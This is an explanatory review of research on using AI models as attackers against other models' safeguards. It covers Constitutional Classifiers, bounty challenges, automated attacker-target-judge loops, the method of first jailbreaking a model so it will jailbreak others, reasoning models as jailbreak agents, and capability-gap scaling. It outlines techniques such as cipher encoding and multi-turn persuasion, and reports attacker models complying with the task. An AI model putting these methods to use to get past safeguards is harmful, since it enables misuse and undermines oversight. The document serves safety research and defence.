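# Using today's frontier AI models to attack the safeguards of the next ones

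## Safeguards, jailbreaks and models used as attackers

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Before releasing a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, developers use red teaming to look for ways to get harmful help from it that it should refuse to give, such as guidance on making a chemical weapon or breaking into a company's network. People once did nearly all of this work. Since 2022 researchers have also used language models for it, and by 2026 developers were using their existing models to search for ways through the safeguards of the next ones. OpenAI built an attacker model, GPT-Red, for training GPT-5.6, and Anthropic built a system called Anvil. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as using Anthropic's model Claude to find jailbreaks and design better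 safeguards.

After a new model is released, outsiders who want to misuse it can also use existing models to attack its safeguards, without the developer's consent. Each better model gives both developers and outsiders a better tool. It is not yet clear which side gains more, and the answer affects which model a company should release first and to whom.

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give that help despite its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) separates jailbreaks that unlock only borderline requests, those that unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which work with small changes on many different harmful requests. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because a single lucky answer is of little use to a non-expert who wants to make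 a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a person needs a long series of detailed, correct answers and cannot check them.

### The layers of safeguard

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. The refusal therefore comes from the same network that would otherwise write the answer. That network can use the whole conversation to decide, but a prepared attacker can often get past it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of a newer defence, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts worked on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had only this protection.

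Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that screen requests to the main model or its answers and block those they classify as dangerous. An input classifier receives only the user's request, while an output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it. Both must run while the user waits, which limits how large and slow they can be.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that a developer can use stronger models for monitoring than for real-time blocking, because monitoring happens afterwards, when nobody is waiting for a response. Monitoring can also cover more than one conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries for a whole account, which can expose harm that no single message would show. When it launched Claude Fable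 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

A newer form of monitoring has Claude rate each conversation for safety right after it replies. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, found that Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so a jailbreak that both systems miss would not appear in them.

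Anthropic warns users or closes their accounts, and it tries to stop banned users from opening new ones with false details. For an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, losing the account may matter more than any single refusal.

Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth". No layer is reliable alone, but an attack has to get past all of them. The argument is weaker if one fault can disable several layers at once, as has happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting turned off blocking for roughly 50,000 contractors. It also turned off logging, so the flagged traffic never reached reviewers.

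### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how its classifiers work, how people attacked them and what they cost. Its Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted content. Listing common medications is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. Anthropic gives this list to a helpful-only model, a version of Claude without refusal training, which writes large numbers of harmful and harmless requests and answers. Software then translates and rewords them, and rewrites some as known kinds of jailbreak. The helpful-only model also invents new attacks for the collection, so one Claude model was already producing attacks to help defend another.

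Anthropic trains two classifiers on this material. The input classifier evaluates the request. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, Anthropic edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

To test a prototype, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, hence the usual phrase "over 3,000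 hours". None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One seemed to, but the researchers traced the result to a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had been triggered.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, used 23.7% more computing, and cut the success rate of the machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But nobody had spent 3,000 hours attacking the improved version, so the impressive result against human attackers applies only to the prototype.

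From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration system with eight questions on chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 got past the first question, and the usual participant count includes only them. They spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. It judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline. The other two winners had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

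The system could be broken within a week, but only by a few skilled people. It helped them that an automated grader showed at once whether an answer was good enough, and that Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, when in normal service it could have patched them. However, the programmer Simon Willison objected that the earlier bounty counted only universal jailbreaks as success, since a partial one would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reply, in effect, is its threat model, in which a weapon-maker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Willison's objection still holds where a little guidance would be enough, and the company concedes that its protection is lower in those cases.

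The next version replaced the input classifier with one that judges the answer together with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and that about 1,700 hours of human red teaming produced no universal jailbreak. A footnote on an intermediate version is more relevant to the use of machines as attackers. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in that version in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty found some with "substantial effort and automated tools".

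Wrongful refusals became a bigger problem again once models became more dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocked many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them. This affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists were affected heavily because almost every biology question triggered the switch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution cut these biology cases by about 85%. The Fable 5 figures are not comparable with the 0.05%, because the newer classifiers also cover hacking and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

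### Attacker, target and judge

Automated attacks follow a loop. An attacker model writes an attempt, and the target model, with its safeguards, answers or refuses. A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether the attempt worked, and the attacker model revises it and tries again. An adaptive attack is one that changes based on the target's responses. The software around the attacker model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

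In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) first used one language model to red team another. The attacker and the target were both Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and a much smaller version of it judged the replies. The attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the attacker further, rewarding it for each offensive reply, and the share rose above 40%. By then, however, the attacker was repeatedly exploiting one weak spot, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

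Human red teamers were still the standard in 2022, when Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* collected 38,961 of their attacks. A year later, some methods had an attacker model refine each prompt using the whole history of its exchange with the target, as in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which took roughly twenty tries. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that failed, so the company trained an attacker with separate rewards for success and for being different from its earlier attempts.

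Such experiments usually measure an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the judge finds that the attack worked. The rate means little without three further facts.

An attack's chance of success depends on how many tries the attacker has. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, that is 63% after a hundred attempts and over 99% after five hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because an adaptive attacker improves as it goes and some requests may never succeed. Still, a defence can fail completely even when the success rate per attempt is tiny. Against the older Constitutional Classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, about two per 100,000. Four of the 13 were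 jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question at half the detail of an unguarded model.

An attacker who knows the design of the classifiers, or gets a score back after each attempt, has a much easier task than someone using a public chat window. In one of Anthropic's internal tests of Fable 5, an automated red teamer had 400 turns on a short hacking task and could restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. A member of the public who tried this would presumably risk a ban. The version under attack matters too. OpenAI notes that testing an early model without its safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities but not the gaps in the planned protection.

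The way answers are graded can affect the result as much as the attack does. In the bounty programme, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions when answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers had to match the unguarded model's in full, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports had mainly exploited the grading, using long or harmless-sounding answers to collect points. The public challenge was also stricter on some questions than on others. The pass mark was 4 points on both the second and sixth questions, but an unguarded model averaged 4.4 on the second and 9.6 on the sixth.

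The paper by Sharma and colleagues shows how much these choices can change a result. It reports two attack success rates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, about 14% and 86%, and either would be very misleading if quoted alone. The lower rate comes from a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts, many of them so heavily reworded that even a model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. For the higher rate, the researchers used only prompts that had worked on such a model, and they required less detail to count an answer as harmful. The two tests also used different releases of Sonnet.

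### One generation against the next

Before releasing a new model (N+1), a developer can use its predecessor (N) to attack it and then repair the weaknesses this reveals. After release, outsiders can use N, or a rival company's model, to attack N+1. People can also use N+1 to attack older models that are still in service. Those older models are often easy to reach. For example, a Fable 5 user whose request triggered a classifier got an answer from Opus 4.8.

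The direction of attack matters because of the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the attacker model and the target model. When N attacks N+1, a weaker model is usually attacking a stronger one, and the reverse is true when N+1 attacks an older model. A developer can also use the unreleased N+1 to attack N+1's own safeguards, which outsiders cannot do until release.

The developer has other advantages. It can attack with a helpful-only model, which never declines to write an attack, while an outsider's model may refuse, or the company that runs it may detect the attempt through its monitoring. An outsider can avoid this by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and removing its safeguards. The developer can also compare each answer with what an unguarded model would have written. An outsider who wants a weapon can't make that comparison, and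 may have to follow the instructions to learn whether they are right. And the developer can bring in help early. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving two government institutes several early versions of the company's classifiers to attack, some of them before the models concerned went into service.

But the developer has to guard every dangerous subject at once while keeping the model useful, usually with a release date approaching. An outsider needs only one way in and can keep looking for as long as the model stays in service. The developer's own search for jailbreaks also carries a risk, since any jailbreak it finds could leak.

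After a model is released, protecting it depends partly on how fast the developer can respond to new jailbreaks. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it could train a new classifier against a reported jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, though putting it into service could take days. In a test on old red-teaming data, retraining on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%, but it also caused more biology questions to be wrongly blocked. The company expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It made that forecast when finding such a jailbreak took a skilled person about 50 hours.

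## Chatbots that jailbreak other chatbots

Most people can't put in the fifty hours of skilled work that a universal jailbreak takes, but that would matter much less if an ordinary chatbot could do the work. Two groups used existing commercial and open-weight models to attack other chatbots, without training the attackers for the task. In both experiments, an attack counted as a success if it got an answer to a single harmful request, and the main obstacle was the target's refusal training. The results therefore don't bear directly on universal jailbreaks or on systems with strong classifiers.

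### Getting a model to agree

A model with refusal training will usually decline to help jailbreak another model. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) got around this by first jailbreaking the model they wanted to use as the attacker. One of them, an experienced red teamer, talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at length until it agreed to help. The red teamer did not disguise the task as fiction or as something harmless, so all later instructions could be plain. The researchers then gave the model some general advice about jailbreaking and saved the whole conversation. When they placed it before a new request, it also got other companies' models to help, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, without any changes, so a person had to do the persuading only once.

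The rest ran automatically. For each harmful request, the software gave the attacker model one of nine broad approaches that the team's human red teamers had used. The attacker model wrote a plan, held a short conversation with the target, received a judge's verdict and reviewed what had gone wrong. If the attempt had failed, the attacker tried again with all the earlier failures still in its context, the text a model can draw on when it writes. After ten failures, the software cleared those failures from the context and moved to the next approach, so a single request could take up to 90 conversations.

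In early trials the attacker models judged their own success, and they often counted answers that looked alarming but contained nothing harmful. The researchers then made GPT-4o the judge. They also added a second judge whose verdicts the attacker never received, and counted an attack as successful only if both judges accepted it. This makes it harder for an attacker to succeed merely by learning what the first judge accepts. GPT-4o was also the main target, which remains a weakness.

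The full test used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for comparing jailbreak methods. These are the shares of the 200 that each attacker got answered:

| Attacker model | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.0% | 96.5% | 91.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0% | 93.5% | 81.5% | 14.5% |
| At least one of the two | 98.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 29.5% |

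The abstract of Scale AI's *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* and the company's summary both attribute the 93% to Sonnet and the 91% to Gemini, but the paper's introduction and detailed results reverse them. The discrepancy matters little, since the difference is four requests in 200.

Expert human red teamers reached 98% against GPT-4o, so the attacker models came close. Against a small model that other researchers had trained specially to resist jailbreaks, people succeeded on only 51.7% of requests and the Gemini attacker on 32.5%. The best purely algorithmic attack, which searches for effective text by trial and calculation, reached 83.3%. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites this experiment as evidence that the most capable attacker models perform "on par with experienced human red-teamers". The results support that claim for GPT-4o but not for the better-defended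 model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also held up well against persuasion by another chatbot. But two earlier attacks of other kinds had succeeded against it on 78% and 91% of a similar set of requests, according to the papers that introduced those attacks. A low success rate for one kind of attacker is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from the others.

Gemini did almost as well against a copy of itself as against GPT-4o. Kritz and colleagues see this as a gap in how developers think about safeguards. A developer may make it very hard to get instructions for a weapon but easier to get help with red teaming. An attacker then needs to break only the weaker protection, and the jailbroken model can look for ways past the stronger one. This worked far less often with Sonnet, which got a copy of itself to comply with only 14.5% of the requests.

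The gap is hard to close because red teaming is legitimate work. The attacker models acted on the premise that they were helping to test safety, which was true in this case. If a developer trained its models to refuse all such requests, outside safety researchers would also be unable to use them for red teaming.

### Willingness and skill

Before the full test, the researchers compared five possible attackers on 50 requests, with GPT-4o as the target. One of them, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly refused to act as the attacker, and when it agreed, it often refused again a turn later. Another, the October version, accepted the role and got GPT-4o to answer nearly all 50 requests. It still sometimes refused, usually while planning its first attempt, so the software checked for common refusal phrases and replied with a prepared reminder.

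The newer Sonnet was the better attacker because it was willing, so the older one's low score reveals little about its skill. GPT-4o agreed to attack after a fairly short conversation but wrote poor attacks, though the researchers say their instructions may not have suited it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accepted the role but never scored above 20%. An outsider choosing an attacker model needs one that is both willing and skilled, and a new release can change either quality.

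These success rates are out of date, because every model in the experiment is several generations old and researchers have since changed the method. In the Scale AI experiment, the attacker could learn from its failures only by rereading them. In *Red-TTT*, which calls automated red teaming "the standard way to find jailbreaks in large language models at scale", Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead retrain the attacker model during the attack, separately for each harmful request. With 120 attempts per request, the average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for a baseline that simply kept sampling.

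### Reasoning models with one page of instructions

The second experiment, reported in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), had a much simpler setup. It used four attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. All four are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The target receives only the final message, so the attacker's planning stays hidden from it.

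Nobody jailbroke these attackers beforehand. Each one got written instructions containing the harmful request, some general approaches and advice on handling refusals, then had a single ten-turn conversation with the target. The human knowledge in the instructions mattered, because when the researchers gave only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers did not seem able to do it.

The study used nine targets and 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven categories, including cybercrime, poison and weapons. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

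The study's best-known result is a success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring reply at least once across the 36 pairs of attacker and target. Each pair produced ten replies per request, so every request had 360 chances, and 97.14% is not how often an attack on a given model works. Even in cybercrime, the category with the most successes, only 7.89% of replies got the top score, compared with 2.31% for drugs.

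The attackers' success rates varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 63 of the 70 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 61, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 and Qwen3 235B on 9. Qwen3 often announced its tactics to the target despite instructions not to, and sometimes it confused the roles and began to argue for safety. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini tended to stop after one success, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. R1 sometimes started refusing once the target had produced something harmful, so its own refusal training still had some effect.

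The targets differed even more. Across all four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply on 63 requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B on 50 each, GPT-4o on 43, OpenAI's o4-mini on 24, and Llama 3.1 70B on 23. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on only 2 and refused in half of its replies. Anthropic had not put Constitutional Classifiers on that model, so refusal training can evidently block many attacks of this kind.

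The researchers ran two control experiments to find out what had caused the jailbreaks. In the first, they put the 70 requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, giving top-scoring replies to three of them (about 4%), so the conversations clearly made a difference. In the second, they used DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker, with the same instructions. It is not a reasoning model, and its weak safeguards seldom stop it from playing such a role. On a random subset of the requests, only 4 of 900 replies got the top score.

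Hagendorff and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that advanced reasoning is essential to a high success rate. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, had a lower average harm score (0.55) than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 did in the control experiment (0.89). At Scale AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which aren't reasoning models either, had success rates above 90% against GPT-4o. Their scaffold made them plan, gave them a judge's feedback and let them try again many times. It seems more likely that a good attack needs planning, which either the model's training or the scaffold can provide. If so, reasoning models mainly made attacks simpler to set up, which still matters for attackers with little expertise.

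The grading was better than in many such studies, but some models filled several roles. Grok 3 wrote the draft requests and was also a target and one of the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge. To check the scores, the three researchers graded 100 replies themselves and agreed closely with the judges' average. But they could verify the accuracy of only some of the harmful answers, so a top score shows only that an answer looked usable. The scores also depend on the scale. In the earlier version of the paper, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), they regraded one set of replies on another group's very similar scale, and the share with the top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%.

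They also tested a simple defence, a fixed safety reminder that the system adds to every message the target receives. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking, 5 of 900 replies then got the top harm score, and the average fell from 1.84 to 0.86. Nobody measured how often the reminder would make a model refuse harmless requests, the problem that made the prototype of Constitutional Classifiers impractical.

### "Alignment regression"

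Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "alignment regression" for the wider danger they see in these results. They mean that each more capable generation can be used more effectively to attack the safeguards of earlier, less capable models, not that newer models are themselves less well behaved. Progress in ability would then make the models in service less safe as a group, even if every new model were well protected when it was released.

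Here a newer model attacks an older one, so the result gives little evidence of how well a developer's current model can test its next one. It is more relevant to old models, whose protection can weaken as better attackers come out, even if nobody changes the models themselves. A company that still runs an old model, or sends blocked requests to one, would have to retest it each time a stronger attacker appears.

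The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment is poor evidence for a trend. The paper says it documents an alignment regression, yet it compares attackers from roughly the same period and does not follow any developer's models over several generations. A target's age explained little about how easily it was jailbroken. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, was harder to jailbreak than the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B. Differences between developers were larger than any that could be attributed to model generation, and attackers of about the same age as Claude Sonnet 4 almost never jailbroke it.

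A proper test would give successive models from one developer the same instructions and the same unchanged target. It would also have to separate skill from willingness, since the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how easily a change in refusals could look like a change in ability. Whoever maintains the old model can also use the stronger attacker. Kritz and colleagues expected better reasoning to help both attack and defence.

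### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Without a helpful-only model, an outsider who wants to attack with a leading commercial model will often have to jailbreak it first, as Scale AI did. If jailbreaking left the model confused or much less able, it would be a weaker attacker.

Researchers call this loss of ability the "jailbreak tax". *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study found losses ranging from almost none to more than 90%. The heaviest losses came from attacks in which a language model rewords the request, including the method that needed about twenty tries. Even when such an attack succeeds, the answer may be useless.

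In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured the tax on newer models. They took 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty hunters and professional red teamers, and applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences. Because the questions were harmless, right and wrong answers were easy to count. The loss is

loss = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ normal accuracy).

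For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Averaged over all jailbreaks and five benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6, set to its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. In percentage points the losses were 20.4 and 7.1. The accuracies behind those averages were:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
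|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology, text questions only) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the loss for Opus comes from the last row. The loss on the other four benchmarks averages about 3.5%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at this setting still beat an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks.

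Much of the difference between the models comes from the 19 of 28 jailbreaks that hide the request in a cipher. Weaker models often fail to decode the question, while stronger models decode it and have enough ability left to answer it. On jailbreaks without a cipher, the models above Haiku generally lose less than a tenth of their accuracy.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so it matters less in practice that they reduce a model's abilities only slightly. One serious exception is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy at maximum effort by about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable. Their results support that advice well for answering questions,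 at least within the one family of models they tested.

The study did not test attacks on other models, so the 7.7% figure doesn't necessarily apply to them. An attacker has to pursue a goal over many turns, interpret refusals and change its plan, which is very different from choosing among a few listed answers. The study found some evidence that jailbreaks reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test with nine of the jailbreaks, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 did open-ended biology research using tools and subagents. It lost 40% of its normal score on average, with individual losses from 1.7% to 75.6%.

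That figure may not carry over to attacks either. In the cipher conditions, the researchers tried to make the agent do the whole job in cipher, as it would have to do to stay hidden from monitoring, and it only partly complied. Scale AI's attackers were jailbroken through an ordinary conversation, then planned and wrote in plain language. Their results against GPT-4o are direct evidence that a jailbroken model can be a useful attacker.

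No one knows how much better those attackers would have been if they had not needed a jailbreak. GPT-4o's weak attacks might have come from lack of skill, unsuitable instructions or the long conversation that had made it willing, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. Comparing a jailbroken model with a helpful-only copy of the same model, using the same targets and the same number of attempts, would settle the question. Only a developer could run that comparison on a leading commercial model.

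Besides losing accuracy, an outsider can have an attack cut short. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both sometimes refused partway through an attack, which tests with harmless questions are not designed to measure. If the attacker model has classifiers of its own, they can also stop an attack that the model itself would have carried out.

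## How the attacker's and the target's abilities decide the outcome

### More than five hundred pairs

Whether a developer's current model can find the weaknesses of a more capable successor depends on how much the gap in their abilities matters. The experiments with chatbots could not show this, because they used only a few attackers, which differed in willingness as well as skill. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) made every attacker willing, then tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target.

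The attackers were 22 open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. All 22 also served as targets, along with five closed models from Google and OpenAI. The researchers gave each attacker a short round of extra training that removed its refusals but kept its general abilities. They then measured those abilities with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The best attacker answered about 62% of the questions correctly.

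Each attacker worked on the first 50 harmful requests in HarmBench and could make up to 25 attempts at each. It used one or both of two methods, the one that originally needed about twenty tries and another that works up to the request over several turns. The attacker graded the target's replies as it went. Afterwards a separate judge model, which had given the attacker no feedback, checked every reply. A request counted as answered if any attempt had worked, and for each attacker-target pair the researchers kept the result of the better method.

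Counting a request as answered if any of 25 attempts succeeds suits a developer better than an outsider. When the researchers gave two of the attackers different judges, the share of requests answered by this measure hardly changed. But a more capable judge was better at picking out the attempt that had worked, which matters most to an outsider who can't check all 25 answers.

### The capability-gap curve

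Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. More capable targets were also harder to jailbreak, and success fell quickly once a target's score passed that of the strongest attacker. Panfilov and colleagues therefore modelled success as a function of the capability gap, which they calculate from the two scores:

δ = logit(*A*) − logit(*T*)

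Here *A* is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and *T* is the target's, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The logit of a fraction *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The gap δ is zero when the two models are equally able and negative when the target is the more able. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line on the same scale:

logit(*S*) = *k*δ + *b*, or equivalently *S* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*k*δ + *b*)))

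*S* is the attack success rate. The slope *k* determines how strongly the ability gap δ affects success, and *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally able. The plot of *S* against δ is an S-shaped curve. A target with better safeguards has a lower *b*, which shifts the curve to the right, so an attacker needs more ability to reach the same success rate.

For the median line across targets, the paper gives *k* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.7. The slope agrees with the paper's results for individual targets, but *b* does not. Of the 23 targets used for the median, only one has a *b* below −0.7, and the middle value is 1.23. The paper also describes attackers as highly effective against targets of equal ability, which fits the higher value. The published −0.7 may be an error, so the example below uses both values.

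Suppose an attacker scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, like the best one in the study. It first attacks a target with the same score, then a successor ten points better, then one that is twenty points better. With *k* = 1.5 throughout, the predicted success rates are:

| Target's score | Gap δ | Success if *b* = −0.7 | Success if *b* = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0 | 33% | 77% |
| 72% | −0.45 | 20% | 63% |
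| 82% | −1.03 | 10% | 42% |

The first ten points roughly halve the odds of success, whichever *b* is right. Even with the lower value, the older model would get answers to about ten of the 50 requests from a successor ten points better. Those answers would give a developer a useful list of weaknesses to repair, but they would disappoint anyone hoping that the successor's greater ability would protect it. However, ten answers to separate requests are much less than a universal jailbreak.

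### How well the curve fits

Differences between targets matter more than a gap of ten or twenty points in ability between attacker and target. When the two are equally able, the fitted curves predict a success rate of 95% against Qwen2.5 32B and under 2% against Llama 2 7B, a much older model. Panfilov and colleagues exclude the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B from the general trend as outliers, and attribute their resistance to heavy safety training. But these outliers may be the most useful cases in the study for judging whether a successor will be safe, because they show that a developer can protect a model of modest ability against much more capable attackers.

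A developer can also lose that protection from one release to the next. At equal ability, the curves predict 52% success against Llama 3 70B and 82% against its successor, Llama 3.1 70B.

The average curve accounts for about 60% of the variation in success rates against its target (R² = 0.60). The fit is much worse for some of the most capable targets, with R² at 0.29 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both were more capable than every attacker in the study, so the curve is least precise in the case that matters most to a developer testing a successor. Its general level was still about right, since a curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models came close to the results for the closed reasoning models. When the gap was below −3.5, the success rate never exceeded 20%. But a gap that large is roughly that between a target scoring 85% and an attacker scoring 15%, which is not much better than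 guessing, and successive models from one developer are rarely so far apart.

The single curve may also overstate how much a target gains from being more capable. If only the gap mattered, *b* would be about the same for all models with similar safety training. But it rises from 1.31 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.83 for the largest, and in the later Llama 3 models from −1.50 at one billion parameters to 1.52 at 70 billion. When attacker and target were equally capable, the larger targets were generally easier to jailbreak. Part of this may be because a very small model often can't give a useful harmful answer even when it complies, and the judge then counts the attack as a failure. Either way, a developer can't assume that making a new model ten points more capable protects it as much as making its attacker ten points less capable would.

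The revised paper, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, has the more cautious title *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*.

### What makes a good attacker

The researchers also compared attackers' success with their scores on separate parts of MMLU-Pro and on other tests. Success correlated more strongly with scores in the social sciences, including psychology, than with scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion and some insight into how the target will react, as human con artists do. They recommend that developers measure these skills before releasing a model, alongside the usual tests of dangerous technical knowledge.

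The recommendation is sensible even if the explanation is wrong. A more capable model scores higher on nearly everything, so all the correlations are high and the differences between them are hard to interpret. The two attack methods also worked through written argument and conversation, which would favour models that are good at persuasion. An attack that relied on writing software might well favour other skills.

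### The forecast for human red teamers

Panfilov and colleagues used the median curve to predict how often human red teamers will succeed against future models. They gave the human a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and assumed that new models would eventually exceed it. With their published values of *k* and *b*, the human's predicted success rate falls from 33% against an equally able model to about 13% against one scoring 95%, and to about 1% against one scoring 99%.

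These figures depend heavily on how the researchers defined the gap. On the logit scale, differences near the top of the exam count for much more than differences in the middle. If the target's score rose from 97% to 98%, which could be little more than noise, the attacker's odds of success would fall by almost half. The researchers also tried using the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores, which fitted the data slightly better. They kept the logit because they expected it to work better for future models with scores near the maximum, but they had no attackers in that range to test this. Under the ratio definition, the human's disadvantage against a perfect model would be smaller than that of the 62% attacker against the 72% target in the example above, and most of the predicted collapse would disappear.

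An exam score also doesn't fully measure a person's ability as an attacker. The two automated methods start afresh on each request, whereas people remember what worked and reuse it, as the paper acknowledges. People can also work together, consult published jailbreaks or use a model as an assistant.

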